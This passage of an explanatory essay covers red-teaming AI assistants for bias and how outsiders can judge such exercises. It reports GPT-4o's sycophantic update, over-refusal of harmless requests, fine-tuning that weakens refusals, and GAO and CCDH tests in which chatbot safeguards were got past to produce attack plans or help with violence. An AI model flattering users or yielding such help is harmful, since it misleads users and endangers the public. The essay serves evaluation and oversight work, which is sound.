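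By the Sunday after the release, the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

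Sycophancy would matter for the invented assistant too. A manager who remarks that new mothers always miss deadlines might give a thumbs-up to feedback that agrees with him. If the company used those ratings as a reward, it would train the assistant to write feedback that reflects its users' prejudices. The applicants couldn't offset those ratings with their own because they never see the assistant's drafts.

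### Why refusal can't close the 5-point gap

The assistant recommended without reservation 83.25% of applicants given white British names and 78.25% of the same applicants given Pakistani names. If the company trained it to refuse more often, and it then refused 10% of all reference requests regardless of name, it would recommend 74.9% of the first group and 70.4% of the second. The gap among the references it wrote would still be five points, and a tenth of applicants would get no reference. Refusing every request would close the gap, but the assistant would then write no references.

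In practice, the assistant might not refuse all applicants equally. If it treated Pakistani names as a sensitive subject, as Llama 3.1 did with mentions of Jewish people, it would refuse those applicants more often and worsen the bias.

The gap is also hard to turn into training data, because each reference may be acceptable on its own. An annotator who compares a warm reference with a cool one can't tell which is right without knowing what the applicant deserves. ReSI's reward has the same limitation, since it scores each answer separately.

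The company could instead train on matched files. Two people would decide, with the names hidden, whether each new applicant file merits a recommendation, and the company would use their decision as the correct answer for both versions of the file. It should include files on which the assistant already treated both names alike. Training only on cases where the applicant with the Pakistani name had lost out could teach the assistant to favour Pakistani names, which would be another overcorrection.

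With reinforcement learning, the company could reward the pair as a whole:

R = Q − k(p_A − p_B)²

Q measures how accurate the references are, p_A and p_B are the shares of references that recommend the applicant under each name, and k sets how much a gap between those shares lowers the score. Without Q, the assistant could get a perfect score by recommending everyone. The company would need to generate many references per file, because with only a few, p_A and p_B would often differ by chance.

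The company would have to test both methods. If it has access to the model's internals, it could also edit the activations, as Karvonen and Marks did. Letting the manager choose the recommendation is probably still the best first step. The company could then use matched files to train the model to remove any remaining difference in warmth.

### Testing again

The company should set aside some of its findings before training begins. It's better to hold out whole kinds of request, such as everything about nurses, or a whole method of attack. A random split isn't enough, because testers often record many rewordings of the same request and some would end up on each side. OpenAI made the test harder still with GPT-Red by training on weaker attacks and testing on stronger ones.

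After retraining, the testers rerun the original requests many times, then run the held-out ones. They also rerun the harmless requests, the tests for other groups and some ordinary tasks, because earlier work found that training against racial bias could make a model more biased about professions. Someone should also use the assistant for a day without a script, and have the authority to delay the launch if it seems wrong. This may reveal problems that the planned tests miss. A sycophancy test would have caught OpenAI's problem, for example, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

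The testers should count refusals and harmful answers separately. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared the two measures while models trained on ordinary instructions. As training went on, the smallest model often complied with more harmful requests, but a smaller share of its answers were harmful. A company that used only one measure would have concluded that the model was getting safer or less safe depending on which it chose.

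If the company trains several versions and picks the best, it also needs to test that version on new requests. Suppose 20 versions all fail on 5% of harmful requests, and the company tests each on 128 requests, the number ReSI used for its checks. More often than not, at least one version will, by chance, fail on two or fewer and appear to have a failure rate below 2%.

Showing that the 5-point gap is gone takes more data than finding it did. Suppose the company repeats the test with 400 new pairs and measures a gap of one point. If about as many pairs split as before, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.3 to 4.3 points. The measured gap isn't statistically significant, but the true gap could still be nearly as large as the old one.

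So the company should decide how small a gap it can accept, say two points in either direction, and require the whole interval to fall within that limit. In the original test, 11.5% of pairs split. If that share stays the same, the interval extends

1.96 × √(0.115 / n)

either side of the measured gap, where n is the number of pairs. With about 1,100 pairs, this is two points, so the assistant would pass only if the measured gap were exactly zero. With about 3,000 pairs, an assistant with no real gap would pass about 80% of the time.

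The company must then repeat the tests whenever the model changes, even if the change has nothing to do with safety. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested what happens when developers train safe models further on harmless data. Training on Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs that adjusted only a small set of added parameters. These runs covered seven models, and the rate of complying with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Training on narrower tasks usually did little harm, but a set of school mathematics problems raised the rate in one model by 23 to 35 points.

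Even runs with the same model and data, but different random starting conditions, differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. If the invented company later trains the assistant on a few thousand good references to teach it a house style, it can't assume that the earlier fixes will still work, or that a second run with the same data will behave like the first.

The company should test the finished product as well as the retrained model. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, although they rarely refused harmless requests. It largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions the models receive on its own website. Another company that builds on the same model without those instructions may not get the same improvement, so it has to run the despairing applicant's conversations on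 its own product.

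## How to judge a red-teaming exercise from outside

Suppose the invented company retrains its assistant and then publishes two sentences: "Experts red-teamed the assistant for bias before launch. After further training, harmful responses fell by 75%." Both could be true, but an employer thinking of buying the assistant couldn't tell from them whether it treats applicants fairly.

### Questions for a developer's report

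In their 2024 review of red-teaming, Feffer and colleagues drew up questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Readers can ask much the same questions about a published report. The invented company might answer them like this:

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| What was in scope? | Stereotyping and demeaning content about 12 groups of applicants, in English only |
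| Who tested, and for how long? | Two employees, an employment lawyer and several paid job applicants, for 400 hours over two weeks |
| Which version did they test? | The launch version on the company's website, with its filters and standing instructions |
| Who judged the responses? | A language model; people read everything it flagged and a random 100 of the responses it passed |
| What did the company fix? | It retrained the assistant on stereotypes about age |
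| What did it retest? | The original requests, a held-out set, and 5,000 harmless requests, of which the assistant now refuses 9% instead of 3% |
| Who could stop the release? | The head of the references feature, who needs the agreement of someone outside the product team to leave a finding unfixed |

The 75% figure leaves out both the extra refusals of harmless requests and the 5-point gap between applicants with white British and Pakistani names.

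Feffer and colleagues would also ask what level of risk the company agreed beforehand to accept, and what the testers stood to gain or lose. They want organisers to justify withholding details and to point out any significant risks they knowingly left untested. An employer in Wales might learn more from a company's statement that it did not test in Welsh than from any failure rate. Readers can rarely compare failure rates across companies, but they can compare how fully each company answers these questions.

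### Two disclosures from 2026

OpenAI answered the questions about the model version and the retesting when it described GPT-Red. But the testing apparently didn't cover bias, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how GPT-5.6 treats different groups.

Readers of Anthropic's disclosure about Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 should check which version the company tested. Anthropic's main remedy for the worse conversations about self-harm was to change the standing instructions on its own website, so a company that builds on either model should ask whether any later test results are for the model alone or for the model with those instructions.

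### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises found through public reports and news stories. These were Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of a model called Gopher, Anthropic's of two versions of Claude, and the 2023 event at DEF CON. The organisers followed no common standard for reporting. They published examples of harmful behaviour in only three cases and released the full set of attacks in only one. Some organisers considered their findings too sensitive to publish.

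None of the organisers published the full cost. They usually disclosed what they spent on crowdworkers but not on experts, who seem to have had more time. In two cases, testing continued for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers and members of the public typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. With so little time, they kept returning to the risks where they could succeed easily, so the harder ones may have gone untested.

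All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers often gave few details of their remedies, so it was hard for outsiders to tell whether the remedies had worked. Feffer and colleagues think internal teams will probably never recommend blocking a release, because of conflicts of interest. Outside teams might, but they often have no power to enforce the recommendation.

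"Security theatre" means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues object to companies and regulators treating red-teaming as an answer to every concern about AI. A developer can then say it red-teamed a model without disclosing what it found or fixed, and the exercise becomes an "approval-stamping process". Feffer and colleagues don't call all red-teaming security theatre, and they accept that companies may do effective work in private.

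The six cases are good evidence of poor disclosure, at least up to 2023, but weaker evidence that red-teaming doesn't stop launches. If a company had abandoned a model after testing it, the public would probably never have heard about the test. Even if the six cases were a random sample, finding no blocked releases among them would be compatible with a true rate of blocked releases as high as 39%.

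The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in October 2024 that developers may delay a launch because of their evaluations. GAO relied on what developers told it, and an expert cautioned that companies may not assign evaluation teams to all their models. OpenAI, by contrast, released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite some expert testers' misgivings.

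Developers have also been slow to act on flaws that outside researchers report. Feffer and colleagues found that most of the weaknesses described in published research persisted, even when the researchers had told the developers. OpenAI did make it harder to extract ChatGPT's training data with one method, but only after the researchers who reported the method published their paper, 90 days after first notifying the company. It also changed its terms of use to forbid the attack.

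### Harms that people disagree about

Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks. They distinguished risks that everyone recognises as dangerous, such as leaking private information, from risks that people define and weigh differently, such as hate speech. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with disputed risks and 19 only with agreed ones. Feffer and colleagues argue that researchers spend too much effort on output that may be acceptable in some contexts, which contributes to over-refusal, and neglect output that is never acceptable.

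If they are right, much of ethics red-teaming deserves a lower priority, since bias and stereotyping are mostly disputed risks. But a phrase like "surprisingly open to new technology" can keep a 61-year-old from getting a job even if people disagree about whether it is insulting. Clear rules can reduce such disagreement, as Röttger and colleagues showed with hateful tweets. The number of papers is also a poor measure of whether a risk gets too much attention, because a disputed harm may need more research.

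A reader can demand that any developer's testers define a harmful output, and justify the definition, before they start. Some of the papers in the review recommend this. A company that does it can't decide afterwards that an embarrassing result was acceptable in context.

### Whose interests the exercise serves

A company could answer every question in the table and still run the exercise mainly for its own benefit. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events to learn how organisers adapt the method to generative AI. They ask whose interests red-teaming protects, who gets to define a problem, and whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

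They found that public events give people a say only over systems that companies have already built. At the invented company, paid applicants can show that the assistant patronises older people, but they get no chance to object to its writing references at all, because the company decided that before inviting them.

Singh and colleagues want red teams to examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it, as well as the model's responses. They point to research on how people's normal routines contributed to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. At the invented company, one such routine would be managers signing references without reading them.

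They still see some value in public events, which can teach people how to use AI while staying alert to its failures. But they want a public debate about what level of safety people can reasonably expect, based on the harms people experience every day, so that developers can address those harms early.

Fairness is a strong argument for involving the people who bear the harm at an earlier stage, because they have little say in the design. Interviews and observation can't show whether involving them earlier would make products less harmful. It would also cost a company more than inviting volunteers for a weekend, since the company might have to change or abandon its plans.

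### The case for one tool among several

Many defenders of red-teaming accept much of this criticism and reply that nobody should use the method alone. Feffer and colleagues cite Chang and Custis, who describe red-teaming as one of several ways to make an AI system more transparent, along with audits, factsheets and model cards (short documents about a model). Feffer and colleagues also cite a policy brief by Friedler and others, including three of the researchers behind the public-interest study. The brief recommends red-teaming, alongside other evaluations, for harms that people can define concretely.

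Feffer and colleagues hold a similar view, and their six cases are some of the best evidence for it. In all six, the developers had also used more systematic methods, such as automatic toxicity scores and human ratings of helpfulness. Red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that these methods seemed to have missed, so they weren't enough on their own either.

Feffer and colleagues list widespread dependence on one model among the problems that red-teaming alone can't solve. For example, if every large employer in a town uses the same assistant, an applicant whom it treats unfairly may get a poor reference from all of them. Someone would have to study the local job market to see the full effect.

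Calling red-teaming one tool among several is a good defence only if the company uses the others. Feffer and colleagues therefore want every report to list any other relevant evaluations of the system, along with the resources used, the results measured against goals set beforehand, and the remedies. When NIST invited comments on red-teaming, even firms with experience of it asked for more concrete guidance.

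### Tests by outsiders

Outside testers don't need the developer's permission to publish, and they have no launch date to meet. In spring 2026, GAO investigators secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most-used chatbots that April. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) explains that the investigators consulted experts to choose two scenarios in which a malicious person plans an attack, one involving mass casualties and the other economic harm. The investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of the scenarios.

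All four chatbots' safeguards responded, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got around them with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and concluded that they were viable.

This shows that the safeguards could fail, but not how often. GAO also labelled the chatbots A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which result. Even with the names, the test would be a poor basis for ranking the chatbots because each one faced only one scenario.

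Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that the companies objected that the test had no control group to show whether a search engine would have provided the same information. This is a fair criticism of any claim about how much danger the chatbots add, but it doesn't change the finding that their safeguards failed.

The companies also said they had strengthened their safeguards since May. Outsiders can't check this by repeating the test, because GAO kept its methods secret to avoid helping attackers. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that GAO had used a paid American account, which has different moderation rules, but a malicious person can also pay for an account.

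GAO tested only for misuse. A similar test for bias could compare the assistant's references with those that managers write unaided. This would show whether the assistant makes hiring fairer or less fair. Even if the managers were more biased, a biased reference from the assistant would still harm the applicant.

Another outside test of the same four chatbots did check for bias. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked the chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, and nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error.

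The 90% combines failures of accuracy, bias and sourcing, so it doesn't measure how often the answers were biased. If only factual errors counted as failures of accuracy, at least 54% of the answers failed solely on bias or sources. But the share that was biased could be anything from zero to 90%. Forum AI also tested how chatbots cover the news, which is different from how they treat a job applicant.

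CCDH and CNN published a test of ten chatbots in March 2026. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the testers included racist, antisemitic and incel language in their prompts to see how the chatbots would respond to someone planning violence. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%. These figures measure help with violence, so they don't show whether the chatbots endorsed the prejudice.

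SOFX, a news site, reports that OpenAI described the method as adversarial tactics meant to bypass its safeguards, and Meta argued that simulated tests don't reflect how real people behave. Both objections are reasons not to treat the results as failure rates for ordinary users, but they don't excuse the responses. Google said it had since given Gemini stricter filters, but someone would have to run a new test to verify that. Outsiders who want to run such tests may have no protection from legal action.

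### What developers must do, and what they have promised

As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, to carry out and document adversarial tests. EU governments adopted the Act on 21 May 2024. The Act set 2 August 2025 as the start date for this duty and 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission could begin enforcing it. It gave developers of models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

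Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those who sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: weapons that could cause mass casualties, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Bias is not among them, but the code also tells developers to look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Widespread discrimination could qualify, though the developer makes the first judgment about whether it does. The invented company rents its model, so the duty to assess risks would normally fall on the model's developer, who may never have tested it on job references.

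President Biden's executive order, since revoked, mentioned discriminatory outputs, but the White House's current approach is voluntary and concentrates on other dangers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an agreement on AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee this work.

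Mascellino's list of risks covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways, but not bias. The auditors assess whether the company's controls work, which doesn't necessarily involve attacking the model themselves. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that the six companies later accepted. They are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. They are also to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. The committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes the problems it finds, so readers should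 ask whether the committee can stop a launch.

The Paris Call, signed on 9 November 2026, is also voluntary. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the signatories promise compliance with rigorous safety standards and independent third-party evaluation. The developers' own promise is weaker, since they will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices.

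*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak. The wording supports this criticism, since a developer could refuse an outside test and still claim to have kept its promise. The agreement focuses on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons, and on loss of control. It doesn't mention bias or discrimination.

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming methods and test results. This could fix the lack of reporting standards that Feffer and colleagues found in 2024. Readers would learn about bias this way only if the signatories chose to test for it and publish the results.
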